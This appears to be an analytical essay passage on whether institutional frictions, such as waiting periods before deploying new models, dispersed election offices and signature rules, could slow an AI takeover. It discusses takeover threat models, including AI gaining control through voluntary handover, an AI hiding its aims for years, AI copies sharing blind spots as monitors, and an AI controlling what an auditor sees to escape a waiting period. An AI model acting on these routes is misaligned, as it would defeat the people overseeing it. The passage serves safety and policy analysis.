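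The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much extra time these measures would provide. The table shows the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The estimates for waiting periods assume that the waiting periods stay in force while AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
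|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

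Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers can keep using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse, so a wait slows them only a little. Both sets of estimates depend on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that the exact numbers are right. But the reason for the small effect seems sound, and it also applies to the six-week delay, during which Anthropic's other research continues.

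A developer could gain more time by stopping all its research, but its rivals would still continue. The developers are in much the same position as the two fishing crews, each of which loses by holding back alone. If each would slow down as long as the others did, their problem is closer to the stag hunt and easier to solve. There is a little evidence that they would. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but they could approve of the proposal without giving anything up. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic wants to slow the race while it is winning.

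A government could impose a common limit, although probably not quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. A limit in one country would leave other countries free to continue. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree largely about whether rival governments could make such a deal and trust each other to keep it.

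### Breaking things is easier than running them

According to the asymmetry argument, an AI would need less cooperation than the people opposing it, because causing harm usually takes fewer cooperating parts than building or governing. The comparison so far has assumed that both sides need the same amount. Suppose a power grid works only if all ten of its control centres work, and an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of disabling each one. The attacker has a 65 per cent chance of disabling at least one, which is enough to stop the grid. Defenders, like the officials behind the Oakland hangar, have to get everything right.

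The argument is strongest for limited damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out how much further a disaster would have to go to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects:

1. An AI's dangerous behaviour has serious effects in the world.
2. Those effects spread widely.
3. People fail to intervene.
4. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
5. People fail to preserve or rebuild what they need to recover.
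6. The loss becomes permanent.

People live in many places under different conditions, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. If each of the six steps had an independent 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 12 per cent chance of happening. In practice the steps would affect each other. For example, an attack that cut off communications would spread the damage and make it harder to intervene.

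An AI that wanted lasting control would lose much of the attacker's advantage, because it would have to get many things right too. It would need to keep power stations, factories and perhaps tax offices working. Similarly, Cortés and his allies destroyed the Aztec government long before the Spaniards controlled its territory.

### Handing over control and taking it back

An AI might not need to attack anything to gain control. *Takeover Not Required*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people will willingly give AI control of important systems because it works better than what they had. Companies can hand over control one at a time, but taking it back from a dangerous AI might require thousands of organisations in rival countries to act at once.

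The essay's historical example is from 1931, when the US government considered honouring Thomas Edison after his death by cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The example shows how quickly people come to depend on a technology, but it is weak evidence of what they would do in an emergency, because the shutdown was only meant as a tribute.

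On 11 September 2001, American air traffic controllers ordered every civilian aircraft to land, and thousands had landed within a few hours. A costly shutdown is therefore possible when the danger is obvious, one authority can order it, and everybody already knows how to comply. The essay's claim that a fast, coordinated response to a rogue AI is "realistically impossible" is too strong as a general rule.

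But a rogue AI might not be obviously dangerous. According to the essay, experts will probably disagree about whether each new system is safe, and no off switch for advanced AI exists. The essay also predicts that shutting AI down will do more harm over time. Suppose a hospital used to save 100 patients a week and now saves 200 with the help of AI. Switching the AI off would lead to 100 more deaths a week, so the hospital's managers would want very good evidence before they agreed to it.

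Delay can help the AI as well as its opponents, because it gives people more time both to study the system and to become dependent on it. A hospital that kept staff who could work without AI, and had them practise doing so, would find it easier to switch the system off.

### Many institutions to capture

One argument for frictions as a safeguard is that an AI would have to control many separate institutions. Thousands of local offices run American elections, for example. Their different procedures make elections harder to improve, but also make it possible that a plan that deceives officials in one county won't work in the next.

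Each additional office also gives people another chance to notice interference. If an AI had to interfere with 20 offices, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88 per cent. If all 20 relied on copies of one AI to look for interference, the copies' shared blind spots could cut that chance to 10 per cent. An office that notices interference must also warn and persuade the others, which is subject to the usual coordination and information frictions.

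A slow change also leaves people in positions where they can object. Narayanan thinks his view of AI as a normal technology is correct unless there is a sudden break, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Narayanan (2026) adds in *What will be left for us to work on?* that even then, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work. If he is right, institutions would still have human staff for some time after AI became able to replace them, and some of those people might notice an AI misbehaving or refuse its instructions.

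They would help only if they were looking for the right thing. An AI that made honest mistakes would probably reveal them during a gradual introduction, as Team Agent did when it kept tagging the vice-president, but one that was hiding its aims could behave well for years. The extra time would then help mainly if researchers used it to develop better ways of inspecting AI, or institutions used it to make themselves harder to capture.

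### When a friction protects people

A friction protects people when it slows the AI but not the people responding to it. Ordinary bureaucracy usually slows both. If every change to an electricity network needs five signatures, an AI will struggle to make a harmful change, but an engineer will also struggle to reverse it. A better rule might require five signatures to give the AI more control and only one to take control away.

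*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for AI companies. A company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a powerful model. For a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and later up to 90, the company could use that version only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could permit early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident, such as an attack by another AI. A public body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

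A company could exaggerate an emergency to escape the wait, and so could an AI that controlled what the auditor saw. Limiting the permission to one version and one purpose reduces the damage if that happens. The rule would also do nothing about models already in use.

Some frictions protect people from one problem while slowing their response to another. The outside reviews of Anthropic's reports saved maintainers from wasting time on false alarms, but they also delayed warnings about real flaws. Whether such a check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how long people can safely wait. A careful review makes sense before an AI takes charge of a power station, when the old system can keep running for another month, but much less sense when people have good evidence that the AI is dangerous and are asking to disconnect it.

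These frictions would not hold back an AI that could do what it wanted without institutions, but the people trying to stop it would still have to convince managers, find volunteers to repair software and wait for governments to agree.
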